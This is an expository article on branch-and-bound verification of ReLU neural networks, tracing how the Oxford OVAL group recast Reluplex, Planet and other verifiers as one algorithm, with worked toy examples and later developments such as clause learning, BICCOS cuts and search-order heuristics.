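# Oxford's OVAL group and branch-and-bound verification of neural networks

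## The verification problem and the Oxford group

Neural network verification is the task of proving mathematically that a trained neural network has a stated property on every input from a given set. The usual example is proving that small changes to a picture do not change the label an image classifier gives it. Between 2017 and 2021, a group at the University of Oxford, working with colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, showed that several competing verification methods were forms of one algorithm, branch-and-bound, which splits a hard minimisation problem into pieces and discards those that cannot contain the minimum. The group then improved the algorithm's parts one at a time. Later verifiers, especially α,β-CROWN, kept some of those parts and replaced others.

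### Testing, attack and proof

Developers normally judge a classifier by counting how many pictures held back from training it labels correctly. This measures average performance, as DeepMind (2019) pointed out in an article on finding bugs in learned models, but not worst-case performance, which can be poor. Lu (2021), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks*, shows a photograph of a pig that a network labels correctly with 91% confidence. After someone adds noise too faint for a person to notice, the same network labels the picture an airliner with 99% confidence.

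Such pictures are called adversarial examples, and a program that searches for them is called an adversarial attack. A successful attack refutes the claim that a network is robust, since one misclassified picture is enough, but a failed attack does not prove the claim. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, the first of the Oxford papers, quoted the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra on this point: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". Jaeckle (2022), in *Towards Robust Machine Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, notes that attacks can miss adversarial examples that exist, and Lu warns of "a false sense of security" when a network has only survived weak attacks.

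A verifier receives a network f, a bounded set C of inputs and a property P of the output, and it must show that P(f(x)) holds for every x in C. For robustness around a picture p with correct label t, these are:

- C: all pictures x in which every pixel differs from the same pixel of p by at most ε
- P: the network's score for t is higher than its score for every other label

If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, every pixel may change by up to 0.01, independently of the others. C then contains uncountably many pictures, so testing cannot check them all. This choice of C is a simplification. Lu observes that nobody has yet defined mathematically which pictures look alike to a person, and a limit on each pixel is a convenient substitute. A proof of robustness covers only the pictures in C, which may not include a slight rotation of the pig, for instance.

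A complete verifier can prove or refute any property, given enough time. An incomplete verifier is usually much faster but sometimes returns "unknown". *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020), the extended journal version of the 2017 paper, covers only complete verifiers, though each of them relies heavily on an incomplete method.

### From a property to the sign of a minimum

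A neural network alternates linear layers with activation functions. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds constants, and an activation function then acts on each result separately. Without activation functions, the network would reduce to a single linear map, as Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues explain in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2025). The most common activation function is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which computes max(x̂, 0) from its input x̂. For negative input it is "off" and outputs 0; otherwise it is "on" and outputs the input unchanged.

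A ReLU is linear as long as it stays on or stays off. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise-linear, meaning that its input set divides into finitely many flat-sided regions and the network computes one linear function on each. Convolutional layers are also piecewise-linear, as are max-pooling units, which output the largest of several numbers. The smooth activation functions sigmoid and tanh are not. Bunel, Lu and colleagues wrote in 2020 that most networks in practical use were piecewise-linear. That claim is now out of date, because the transformers behind today's language models contain the softmax function, which is not piecewise-linear.

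A linear program is the problem of minimising a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities, and computers solve such problems efficiently. If a network were linear throughout, verifying a linear inequality about its output would take a single linear program. To keep as much of that simplicity as possible, the Oxford papers rewrite every question in a canonical form, where the network has one output and the property holds exactly when that output is positive for every input in C.

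Suppose the property is c·f(x) > b, for fixed weights c and threshold b. Adding a linear layer with weights c and bias −b makes the network's output c·f(x) − b. The property holds on C exactly when the minimum of this output over C is positive. If the minimum is zero or negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample.

Properties that join several inequalities also need max units. The margin mᵢ of each inequality is its left side minus its right side. "At least one inequality holds" (OR) becomes max(m₁, m₂, …) > 0. "All of them hold" (AND) becomes min(m₁, m₂, …) > 0, and a network can compute that minimum as −max(−m₁, −m₂, …). Robustness is an AND with one margin for each wrong label. If the right label scores 0.7 and 1.3 higher than two wrong labels, the added layers output −max(−0.7, −1.3) = 0.7, the smaller of the two margins. Max units need only additions and a ReLU, because max(p,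 q) = p + max(q − p, 0).

Bunel and colleagues concede that this rewriting doesn't make any problem easier, but it lets one procedure handle a property with several OR clauses, which earlier methods had to split into separate queries. It also gives a numerical answer. If the minimum is positive, it is the margin by which the property holds.

Their running example is small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2, and two hidden ReLUs:

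- â = x₁ + x₂ and b̂ = −x₁ − x₂
- a = max(â, 0) and b = max(b̂, 0)
- y = −a − b

The task is to prove that y > −5 or, in canonical form, that y + 5 is always positive. A person can quickly see that one of a and b is always zero while the other equals |x₁ + x₂|. So y = −|x₁ + x₂|, which reaches its minimum of −4 at the corners (2, 2) and (−2, −2), and the property holds with a margin of 1. A verifier has to prove the property using a procedure that also works on networks with thousands of ReLUs.

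### Ambiguous ReLUs

The procedure that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which computes a lower and an upper limit for every quantity in the network, one layer at a time. To find the lower limit of a weighted sum, it uses the lower limit of each input with a positive weight and the upper limit of each input with a negative weight. For the upper limit, it does the reverse. In the example, â and b̂ each lie between −4 and 4. The limits on a hidden ReLU's input are called its intermediate bounds, l and u. After the ReLUs, a and b each lie between 0 and 4, so y lies between −8 and 0.

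A lower bound of −8 is correct, but it does not prove that y > −5. Interval arithmetic treats a and b as independent, although both depend on the sum x₁ + x₂. For y to reach −8, that sum would have to equal 4 and −4 at the same time.

The intermediate bounds do settle the state of some ReLUs. If l is zero or more, the ReLU is on for every input in C and a verifier can delete it. If u is zero or less, it is off and its output is the constant 0. Only an ambiguous ReLU, with l negative and u positive, still bends the function. In the example both ReLUs are ambiguous, which leaves four combinations of states, and in each of them the network is linear:

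| a | b | Possible values of x₁ + x₂ | Smallest y |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | 0 to 4 | −4 |
| off | on | −4 to 0 | −4 |
| on | on | 0 only | 0 |
| off | off | 0 only | 0 |

Solving four linear programs therefore gives the exact minimum. With k ambiguous ReLUs, the number of combinations can reach 2ᵏ, which is more than a quadrillion when k = 50.

No known method avoids this growth in every case. The search for a counterexample is NP-complete, which means that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but a fast way to find one would also give fast methods for a huge class of problems that have no known fast method. Proving that no counterexample exists belongs to the related class coNP. Katz and colleagues, who built the early verifier Reluplex, published a proof of NP-completeness in 2017. To show that the problem lies in NP, they argued that one can guess an input, run the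 network and check the output. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) finds a gap in this argument, because an input is a list of real numbers, and guessing them works only if something limits how many digits they need. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) closes the gap by guessing whether each ReLU is "on" or "off" instead. Once those states are known, the remaining problem is a linear program, which is easy to solve, so the difficulty lies in finding the right states.

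Verification remains hard even when the network's shape is restricted. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that it is coNP-hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output. For deep, narrow networks, *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that the search for a counterexample is NP-complete at a width of four neurons. These results concern the worst case. A particular trained network with a small ε may have few ambiguous ReLUs, and Bunel and colleagues stress that difficulty depends on ε as well as on the size of the network. A larger ε widens the intermediate bounds, which makes more ReLUs ambiguous.

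### The triangle relaxation and the big-M encoding

A verifier can get a better bound than interval arithmetic, without going through the combinations, by replacing each ambiguous ReLU with linear inequalities that its true behaviour always satisfies. The triangle relaxation uses three, for input x̂ and output x:

- x ≥ 0
- x ≥ x̂
- x ≤ u(x̂ − l)/(u − l)

On a graph of x against x̂, the ReLU is a bent line from (l, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u). The inequalities enclose the triangle with those corners, which is the smallest convex region that contains the bent line. Ehlers introduced the relaxation in 2017 in a verifier named Planet, and the Oxford papers call it the Planet relaxation. The relaxed problem is a linear program. It allows all the values the real network can produce and some it cannot, so its minimum is a lower bound on the true minimum.

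In the example, the third inequality gives a ≤ (â + 4)/2 and b ≤ (b̂ + 4)/2. Since b̂ = −â, adding the two gives a + b ≤ 4, hence y ≥ −4, and one linear program has proved the property. (The 2020 paper prints −3 and 5 as the refined bounds on y at this step. That must be a slip, because the input (2, 2) gives y = −4. The printed figures are the interval bounds on y + 5.)

The bound equals the true minimum here only by luck. At x₁ = x₂ = 0, the relaxation permits a = b = 2 and y = −4, where the real network outputs 0. In a deeper network, such impossible values pass into the next layer, and the bound can drop well below the true minimum. The triangle's area is −l·u/2, so tighter intermediate bounds rule out more of these values. With l = −4 and u = 4 the area is 8, and with l = −2 and u = 2 it is 2. A verifier can tighten the intermediate bounds by applying the relaxation layer by layer, solving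 one linear program for l and another for u at every hidden unit. This is slow on a large network, and much of the group's later work looks for bounds of similar quality with less computation.

The ReLU also has an exact description, at the cost of a variable δ that may only be 0 or 1. In the "big-M" encoding, which Bunel and colleagues take from earlier work on robustness, the constraints are:

- x ≥ 0 and x ≥ x̂
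- x ≤ u·δ
- x ≤ x̂ − l(1 − δ)

When δ = 0, the second line forces x to 0, and the ReLU is off. When δ = 1, the third line forces x down to x̂, and the ReLU is on. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solving one is NP-hard in general, though good commercial solvers exist.

Dropping the whole-number condition, so that δ may take any value between 0 and 1, turns the encoding into the triangle relaxation. The second line then requires δ to be at least x/u, and the third requires it to be at most (x̂ − l − x)/(−l). Such a δ exists only if x ≤ u(x̂ − l)/(u − l), which is the slanted side of the triangle. Restoring the whole-number condition for a single ReLU splits the problem in two, with that ReLU fixed on in one half and off in the other. A general-purpose solver can do this without using anything specific to neural networks. Bunel and colleagues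 asked how much a solver written for networks would improve on it.

### The people

According to its web page, the University of Oxford's *Optimization for Vision and Learning (OVAL)* group belongs to Information Engineering, a part of the Department of Engineering Science, and its research includes "global optimization for neural network verification". The central figure was M. Pawan Kumar, who supervised the doctoral theses of Jingyue Lu and Florian Jaeckle and co-supervised Alessandro De Palma's with Philip Torr.

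Torr leads a larger group in the same department. According to the University of Oxford's *Computer Vision and Machine Learning* page, it formed in 2005, moved to Oxford in 2013 and has 25 to 30 people at any one time. The two groups overlapped. The larger group's website, Torr Vision, lists Kumar, Rudy Bunel and Pushmeet Kohli among its former doctoral students, and Lu and Jaeckle both thank Bunel as a colleague in OVAL. Kumar took his doctorate at Oxford Brookes University in 2008 and then worked at Stanford and the École Centrale Paris, according to his Coursera profile, before returning to Oxford as an associate professor.

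Bunel was first author of both the 2017 paper and its 2020 extension, and presented the same programme in a thesis, *Formal verification of neural networks* (2019). Ilker Turkaslan, also at Oxford, co-authored both papers. Lu, from the Department of Statistics, joined for the 2020 version and later worked on learned branching rules. Jaeckle used graph neural networks, which operate on data arranged as nodes and links, first to find adversarial examples and later to compute lower bounds. *Efficient neural network verification and training* (De Palma, 2023) collected the fast bounding algorithms and the parallel branch-and-bound code that became the group's own verifier.

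Two co-authors came from DeepMind. Kohli, who worked on the first papers, set up the company's Safe and Reliable AI team, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, and now leads its AI for Science and Strategic Initiatives unit. According to his profile at the research training programme MATS, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham helped found DeepMind's robust and verified AI team, left to start an AI security group at the software company ServiceNow, and has since returned to Google DeepMind as a senior staff research scientist. Leonard Berrada, another of Kumar's doctoral students, joined the robust and verified AI team after Oxford. De Palma is an assistant professor at the London School of Economics, after research posts at Imperial College London and Inria in Paris. The collaboration continued after the Oxford years, and the publication index RankDBLP lists a 2024 conference paper by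 De Palma, Bunel, Dvijotham, Kumar and others.

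## Reluplex and Planet recast as branch-and-bound

Two solvers written specifically for neural networks, Reluplex and Planet, existed by 2017. Both came from satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a field of automated logic, and both determine whether a counterexample exists. Bunel and colleagues turned that question into a minimisation problem and showed that the two solvers then carry out the steps of branch-and-bound, an optimisation method from 1960. Their paper, which appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2018, uses the comparison to identify which steps could be improved. The comparison covers most of what the two solvers do but leaves out a technique that later verifiers brought back.

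### The algorithm

The algorithm keeps a list of subproblems, each of them the original problem restricted to some of the inputs. It also keeps two numbers. U is the lowest output found so far on any actual input, so the true minimum is at most U. L is a proven lower limit on the minimum. The paper's 22 lines of pseudocode do the following:

1. Set U to infinity and L to minus infinity, and put the whole problem on the list (lines 2–4).
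2. While U − L exceeds a small tolerance, take one subproblem off the list and split it into parts (lines 5–7).
3. For each part, compute an upper and a lower bound on the network's minimum there (lines 8–10).
4. If the part's upper bound is below U, lower U to that value and delete every listed subproblem that can no longer beat it (lines 11–14).
5. If the part's lower bound is below U, add the part to the list. Otherwise drop it (lines 15–17).
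6. Set L to the smallest lower bound on the list and return to step 2 (line 19).
7. When the loop ends, return U (line 21).

Dropping a part is safe because no input in it can give an output below U, and an input elsewhere already gives U. If the list becomes empty, U is the minimum. As printed, the loop splits the whole problem before computing any bound. A practical verifier bounds the whole problem first, since that bound may be enough to answer the question.

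Verification needs only the sign of the minimum, so a verifier can start with U = 0 instead of infinity. It then drops every part whose lower bound is above 0 and stops as soon as it finds an input with a negative output, which is a counterexample. If no parts remain, it has proved the property. Instead of computing a lower bound for a part, the verifier can add the constraint that the output is at most 0 and check whether the relaxed problem still has a solution. If it has none, the part contains no counterexample.

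The pseudocode calls four functions without specifying how they work. The search strategy picks the next subproblem, and the branching rule divides a subproblem into parts that must cover it without overlapping. The other two functions compute an upper and a lower bound. An upper bound is much easier to compute, because running the network on any input in the subproblem gives one. A lower bound must hold for every input in the subproblem, so a verifier usually gets it by minimising over a relaxation.

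The procedure always ends when it splits on ReLUs, because a network with k ambiguous ReLUs allows at most k splits along any path, and the linear program at the end of a full path is exact.

### A proof in five nodes

The toy network of Bunel and colleagues, with b̂ = −x₁ − x₂, shows none of this, because the triangle relaxation proves its property at once. Changing one weight, that of x₁ in b̂, gives a network that needs branching. The inputs again lie between −2 and 2:

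- â = x₁ + x₂ and b̂ = x₁ − x₂
- a = max(â, 0) and b = max(b̂, 0)
- y = −a − b, and the task is to prove that y > −5

The true minimum is −4. When both ReLUs are on, y = −2x₁, and when only one is on, y is −(x₁ + x₂) or −(x₁ − x₂). None of these can fall below −4.

The intermediate bounds are the same as in the original network, so interval arithmetic again gives −8, and the triangle relaxation again gives a ≤ (â + 4)/2 and b ≤ (b̂ + 4)/2. Since â + b̂ = 2x₁, a + b is at most x₁ + 4, which is at most 6. The relaxation therefore gives a bound of −6, which is better than −8 but still does not prove the property, so the verifier has to split.

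Suppose the verifier splits on a. In the "off" half, a = 0 and only b contributes, so y ≥ −4. The "on" half adds the constraint â ≥ 0 and replaces a with x₁ + x₂. This removes the error in a but not in b. At the input (2, 2), a is correctly 4, but b̂ = 0 and the triangle still allows b = 2. The bound stays at −6, and the verifier splits this half on b.

| Subproblem | Lower bound on y | Result |
|---|---|---|
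| Whole problem | −6 | split on a |
| a off | −4 | drop |
| a on | −6 | split on b |
| a on, b off | −4 | drop |
| a on, b on | −4 | drop |

The search tree has five nodes, and the fourth combination of ReLU states (both off) doesn't need a separate one. In canonical form, where the output is y + 5, the bounds in the table become −1, 1, −1, 1 and 1.

This proof doesn't use upper bounds, but they matter when a property is false. If the task were to prove y > −3, the verifier could run the real network on an input where the relaxation reaches −6, such as (2, 0). The output is y = −4, so (2, 0) is a counterexample and the search ends before any split.

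A verifier can also split the range of an input. Cutting x₁ at 0 gives bounds of about −2.67 for the negative half and −5.33 for the positive half. Cutting x₂ at 0 within the positive half gives a bound of −5 for each quarter, which just fails to prove y > −5. One more cut in each of these quarters finishes the proof, for a total of nine nodes. ReLU splits need fewer nodes here because the network has only two ReLUs. Input splits can work better for a network with few inputs and hundreds of ReLUs.

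### Reluplex

SAT solvers look for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. An SMT solver pairs a SAT solver with a second solver for another kind of constraint, such as linear inequalities. The straightforward way to give a network to an SMT solver is to write each ReLU as "on or off" and let the SAT solver try the combinations. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found this practical only for very small networks, so they postponed the choice between on and off for as long as possible.

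Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex gives every variable a value, finds one that is outside its limits, and corrects it while keeping all the equations true. Reluplex stores each ReLU as two variables, x̂ and x, and temporarily allows x to differ from max(x̂, 0). It repairs violated linear constraints first, then picks a ReLU for which x and max(x̂, 0) still differ and changes either x̂ or x to correct this.

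In the example above, a counterexample would need y ≤ −5. Starting with every variable at 0, the solver might set a = 1 and b = 4, so that y = −5. This makes b inconsistent with b̂, which is still 0. Raising b̂ to 4 forces the inputs to (2, −2), which satisfies every linear constraint but makes â = 0, so a should also be 0. Lowering a to 0 raises y to −4. Raising â to 1 instead, while b̂ stays at 4, would require x₁ = 2.5, which is out of range.

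Such repairs can go on forever, so Katz and colleagues have Reluplex count the repairs to each ReLU and split the problem on any ReLU whose count reaches five. Many problems need few splits or none. In their small example, the solver found the input it was looking for by repairs alone. On larger networks from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often determined the state of the rest, because each split tightened the limits on other variables.

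Bunel and colleagues treat the split as the branching rule, with the number of repairs determining which ReLU to branch on. The repairs search for an upper bound below 0, which would mean a counterexample had been found. The linear constraints without the ReLU condition are a relaxation, and if they have no solution, the verifier drops the subproblem. As far as they could tell, Reluplex visits subproblems in no particular order.

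### Planet and the tighter relaxation

Planet, introduced by Ehlers (2017) in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, again leaves the choice of ReLU states to a SAT solver but solves linear programs much more often. The SAT solver fixes some ReLUs as on or off. Before each further choice, a linear-programming solver checks whether the triangle relaxation still has a solution with the states chosen so far. If it doesn't, Planet rules out every combination that includes those states.

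Fixing a ReLU's state in this way is the same branching rule as in Reluplex. The main difference is in the bounds. For an ambiguous ReLU, the two relaxations share the constraints x ≥ 0 and x ≥ x̂ and differ in the upper limit on x:

- Reluplex: x ≤ u
- Planet: x ≤ u(x̂ − l)/(u − l)

Since x̂ never exceeds u, the fraction (x̂ − l)/(u − l) is at most 1, so Reluplex allows every point that Planet allows. Reluplex also allows points that Planet excludes. For example, when x̂ = l, x must be 0 in Planet but can be anything up to u in Reluplex. With l = −4 and u = 4, Reluplex's region has three times the area of Planet's triangle.

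At the input (2, 0) in the running example, the real network gives a = b = 2 and y = −4. The triangle allows a = b = 3 and y = −6, and Reluplex's looser relaxation allows a = b = 4 and y = −8, which is no better than interval arithmetic. Proving y > −5 takes the same five-node tree with either relaxation. Proving y > −7 instead would take only the first node with the triangle, but still all five with Reluplex's relaxation.

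In Planet, Ehlers leaves the choice of which ReLU to split to the variable-selection heuristics of the SAT solver, Minisat. Bunel and colleagues say that Planet has no heuristic for this choice, which is inaccurate, though they may have meant that Minisat's heuristics aren't specific to neural networks.

When computing Planet's intermediate bounds, Ehlers also adds the property as a constraint, and minimises and maximises every variable over the inputs that could still be counterexamples. Bunel and colleagues' description of these bounds as computed layer by layer therefore also needs correcting. On the running example, Ehlers's method proves the property in two rounds of tightening, without branching. A counterexample needs a + b ≥ 5, and the relaxation gives a + b ≤ x₁ + 4, so x₁ must be at least 1. Then â and b̂ are both at least −1 instead of −4. Rebuilding the triangles with l = −1 gives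 a + b ≤ 8(x₁ + 1)/5, which is at most 4.8, so no counterexample can exist.

### ReluVal, Neurify and integer programming

The 2020 journal version extends the comparison to verifiers that use no SMT solver. ReluVal, from *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), splits inputs and replaces plain intervals with symbolic ones, whose lower and upper limits are linear formulas in the inputs. In the running example, interval arithmetic puts â + b̂ between −8 and 8, but a symbolic interval keeps the formula 2x₁ and gives −4 to 4. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey, likewise divides ReluVal into a symbolic bounding step and a search that refines the input intervals. ReluVal chooses which input to split by estimating each one's influence from the gradient, which is how fast the output changes with that input.

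Its successor Neurify, from *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), splits ReLUs instead of inputs, because splitting inputs scales poorly when there are many of them. It uses gradients to choose which ones to split. Neurify builds its relaxation from symbolic bounds and checks it with a linear-programming solver, although Bunel and colleagues write that it calls the solver instead of computing symbolic bounds. When the solver proposes a counterexample, Neurify tests it on the real network and splits further if the counterexample doesn't hold there.

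Integer-programming solvers also fit the branch-and-bound framework. They branch on the big-M variable δ (0 for off, 1 for on) and get lower bounds by letting it take fractional values.

| Method | Next subproblem | What it splits | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | no stated priority | a ReLU repaired too often | linear constraints with x ≤ u |
| Planet | order of the SAT solver | a ReLU chosen by the SAT solver | triangle relaxation |
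| ReluVal | no stated priority | an input chosen by gradient | symbolic intervals |
| Neurify | no stated priority | a ReLU chosen by gradient | symbolic relaxation and linear solver |
| Integer programming | the solver's own rules | a 0-or-1 variable δ | relaxation with fractional δ |
| Oxford's 2018 versions | smallest lower bound first | an input or a ReLU | triangle relaxation, rebuilt for each subproblem |

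The methods differ more in how they find upper bounds. Reluplex looks for counterexamples through its repairs, and the Oxford versions run the network on random inputs from each subproblem. Planet reports a counterexample only after it has fixed the state of every ReLU, which can take a long time when a property is false.

The table makes it easy to combine a bound from one method with a branching rule from another, and the Oxford group did so. An experiment by Ehlers had already suggested that these parts could be separated. Gurobi, a commercial integer-programming solver, was slightly faster than Planet on most of the same problems when Ehlers added Planet's linear constraints to them, but it was too slow to be practical without those constraints.

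### Conflict analysis

In the branch-and-bound algorithm printed in the paper, subproblems share only the value of U. A verifier that starts with U = 0 therefore shares nothing between subproblems until it finds a counterexample and stops. For example, if it proves that no counterexample has ReLUs 1 and 3 both off, it has to prove this again when the same combination comes up in another part of the tree.

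SAT solvers avoid this repetition through conflict analysis. When a set of choices fails, the solver works out which of them caused the failure and records a new rule, called a conflict clause, that forbids that combination everywhere. It can also undo several choices at once. Reluplex includes a form of this. In an example from Katz and colleagues, a contradiction follows from the fifth of eight nested splits, but Reluplex only finds it after the eighth, so it undoes splits 8, 7 and 6 together.

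Planet has a procedure for shortening the clauses it records, because a clause that names two ReLUs rules out far more combinations than one that names twenty. Ehlers gives each chosen ReLU state a slack variable, which measures how much its constraint must be relaxed for the linear program to have a solution. Planet minimises a weighted sum of the slacks, removes the slack from the constraint that needs the most, and repeats until the program has no solution. The constraints without slack are then enough to produce the conflict, so only they enter the clause.

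Bunel and colleagues mention in one sentence that Reluplex and Planet both use conflict analysis for extra pruning. Their own algorithm has no step for this analysis, and the verifiers they built from that algorithm did not include one. The description "special case of branch-and-bound" is therefore accurate for how Reluplex and Planet split and bound, but it leaves out part of how they prune.

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, built a verifier named NeuralSAT on DPLL(T), the standard design of an SMT solver. NeuralSAT represents each ReLU's state with a true-or-false variable and bounds the network with fast methods of the kind used in α,β-CROWN, the leading GPU verifier. When the bounds refute a set of choices, NeuralSAT learns a clause that rules them out. It can also restart, abandoning all its current choices but keeping the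 clauses, so that it can try the ReLUs in a different order without repeating refuted combinations.

The paper's small example also has two ReLUs. NeuralSAT first assumes that the second ReLU is off and finds that no counterexample is possible, so it learns a clause requiring that ReLU to be on. With that constraint, the input to the first ReLU is at least 0.5, so that ReLU must be on too. A linear program then rules out the last case, so only one ReLU needed a split. A branch-and-bound verifier that recomputes its intermediate bounds after each split would also fix the first ReLU, but the Oxford framework does not store learned clauses.

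According to Duong and colleagues, clause learning and restarts together increased the number of problems verified on one hard benchmark by 53%. NeuralSAT came second to α,β-CROWN across benchmarks from the annual verification competition. Duong and colleagues also write that Reluplex and Planet gave up the benefits of clause learning by moving the on-or-off choice out of the SAT solver. This fits Reluplex but not Planet, whose SAT solver makes those choices, learns clauses and keeps them after restarts. Planet's weakness was more likely that it computed bounds slowly, since it spent most of its time solving linear programs.

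Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, brought the idea into α,β-CROWN in another form. Their method, BICCOS, turns each refuted subproblem into a linear inequality, called a cutting plane or cut. If ReLUs 1 and 3 cannot both be off in a counterexample, then δ₁ + δ₃ ≥ 1. In general, if the refuted subproblem has p ReLUs fixed on and some others fixed off, the cut is:

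(sum of δ over the "on" ReLUs) − (sum of δ over the "off" ReLUs) ≤ p − 1

A clause has no effect until the solver has fixed all but one of its ReLUs. A cut can help earlier because the relaxation allows fractional δ. For example, the cut excludes δ₁ = δ₃ = 0.4, so it may raise the lower bound of a subproblem in which neither ReLU has been split.

BICCOS shortens its cuts too. It scores how much each fixed ReLU contributed to the refutation, drops those that contributed little, and checks that the bound still holds. Before the main search, it also grows several shallow trees from different starting ReLUs to collect cuts. In the running example, one tree would start with a and another with b. The "off" half of each tree has a bound of −4, which gives the cuts δₐ ≥ 1 and δ_b ≥ 1. With both cuts, the relaxation becomes exact, y = −2x₁, and its minimum of −4 proves the property without a second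 level of splits. The cuts mean that both ReLUs would have to be on in any counterexample, though they may be off for other inputs.

An earlier version of α,β-CROWN got its cuts from an integer-programming solver, which might not find any in time on large networks. Zhou and colleagues report that BICCOS generates hundreds of useful cuts during a search and verifies more problems than other leading verifiers on many benchmarks, including image classifiers too large for the older method. BICCOS was part of the version of α,β-CROWN that won the 2024 competition.

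*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) notes that several verifiers learn clauses but that no known verifier derives them from proofs. *PICID* (2025) describes one that does. When it refutes a subproblem, it writes a proof, traces the proof backwards to find which splits the proof used, and puts only those splits in the clause. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes how to reuse clauses from one verification task in the next. A clause learned for all pictures within ε = 0.02 of an original stays valid for ε = 0.01, because any counterexample in the smaller set would also be in the larger one. The clause may not be valid for a larger ε.

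### Search order

The remaining part, the choice of the next subproblem, received little attention in the early verifiers. There was little reason to study it for true properties, because the verifier has to refute the same subproblems in any order if no information passes between them and the branching rule depends only on the current subproblem. Order matters when the property is false, because the search can stop at the first counterexample. It also matters when a verifier learns clauses or cuts, because those learned from early subproblems can help refute later ones.

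In 2025, Zhang, Fukuda and colleagues, in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, tested a verifier named Oliva that visits the most suspicious subproblem first. A subproblem's score is:

λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · p/p_min

Here depth is the number of splits so far, K is the number of ReLUs in the network, p is the subproblem's lower bound, and p_min is the reference value that scales it. Both p and p_min are negative, so a lower p gives a higher score. The score includes depth because each split removes some of the relaxation's error, so a bound that is still negative after many splits is more likely to reflect a real counterexample. The weight λ is 0.5 by default.

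In the paper's example, the whole problem has a bound of −2.1 and its two halves have bounds of −1.8 and −2. A verifier that takes subproblems in order of arrival splits the first half, finds no counterexample there, and then finds one in the second half. Oliva starts with the second half and avoids two bound computations. In case the score is misleading, a variant of Oliva borrows from simulated annealing, an optimisation method that makes many random choices at first and fewer later.

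The tests used 690 robustness problems on five image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The greedy version solved 539 and the annealing version 510, while the same verifier taking subproblems in order of arrival solved 276. As expected, the gains came mostly from false properties, where average speed-ups on the five networks ranged from about 1.3 to 6, compared with 0.84 to 1.5 for true properties. Oliva also solved more problems than NeuralSAT (343) and α,β-CROWN (307), but the machine had no GPU, the hardware α,β-CROWN was designed for. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) pursues the same goal with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs.

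Zhang and colleagues describe taking subproblems in order of arrival as the classic branch-and-bound strategy, but the Oxford versions of 2018 already took the subproblem with the smallest lower bound first. Oliva's greedy version follows nearly the same rule when λ = 0, which gives depth no weight. In a test of different weights on 25 problems, λ = 0 was on average 3.39 times as fast as order of arrival, and the best setting, λ = 0.5, was 4.69 times as fast. On those problems, at least, the 2018 rule would have given most of the improvement.

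## The first comparative benchmark, 2017–2018

In November 2017, Bunel and colleagues published what they described as the first experimental comparison of verifiers for piecewise-linear networks. The paper was originally subtitled "A comparative study", and the code released with it, oval-group's *PLNN verification*, still uses that title. The group wrote programs to translate each problem between the solvers' file formats, ran Reluplex, Planet and integer programming on the same machine, and added three branch-and-bound verifiers of its own. On a set of aircraft problems, the best of the three solved 98% within an hour, while Reluplex, the best of the older methods, solved 79% in two hours.

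### The test problems

CollisionDetection, which comes from Ehlers's work on Planet, consists of 500 properties of one small network. The network takes six numbers that describe the paths of two vehicles and predicts whether they will collide. It has a layer of 40 hidden units with max-pooling and another of 19. A property holds if the prediction stays the same throughout a region around a training example. The regions come from a binary search for the largest size at which the property holds, so some properties only just hold or only just fail. This makes the set a better test of a solver's accuracy than of its speed.

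ACAS has 188 properties, which Katz and colleagues released with Reluplex. The properties describe how an airborne collision-avoidance system should behave in various scenarios. The system's networks take five sensor measurements and score each of five horizontal manoeuvres, and the system recommends the one with the lowest score. Each network has six layers of 50 ReLUs, and this greater depth makes ACAS much harder than CollisionDetection.

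Neither set shows what makes a problem hard, because the networks within each set have the same shape. Bunel and colleagues therefore made a third set, PCAMNIST, from the MNIST handwritten digits. They reduced each picture to a few numbers by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the pictures vary most. They then trained networks to tell odd digits from even ones. Each property limits how far the "odd" score can exceed the "even" score, and changing that limit makes the property true or false by any chosen margin.

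The basic PCAMNIST problem has 10 inputs, four layers of 25 hidden units and a margin of 1,000. The others change one of these at a time:

- inputs: 5 to 784
- layers: 2 to 7
- hidden units per layer: 10 to 100
- margin: −10,000 to 10,000, where a negative margin means that the property is false

This gives only 27 problems, and Bunel and colleagues advise caution in generalising from them.

Each solver had two hours per property, 20 GB of memory and one processor core. If a solver reported a counterexample, the group ran the real network on that input. If the output satisfied the property, the problem counted as unsolved, even if the property was false. The group had no similar check for proofs, so a wrong one would show up only if another solver found a real counterexample.

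### Three new verifiers

The new verifiers are called BaB, BaBSB and reluBaB. All three get their lower bounds by solving a linear program over the triangle relaxation, and they differ in how they split a problem:

- BaB cuts the longest edge of the input region in half.
- BaBSB tries a cut through the middle of every input and picks the one that a cheap bound favours. SB stands for "smart branching".
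- reluBaB fixes the first ambiguous ReLU in the earliest layer that has one.

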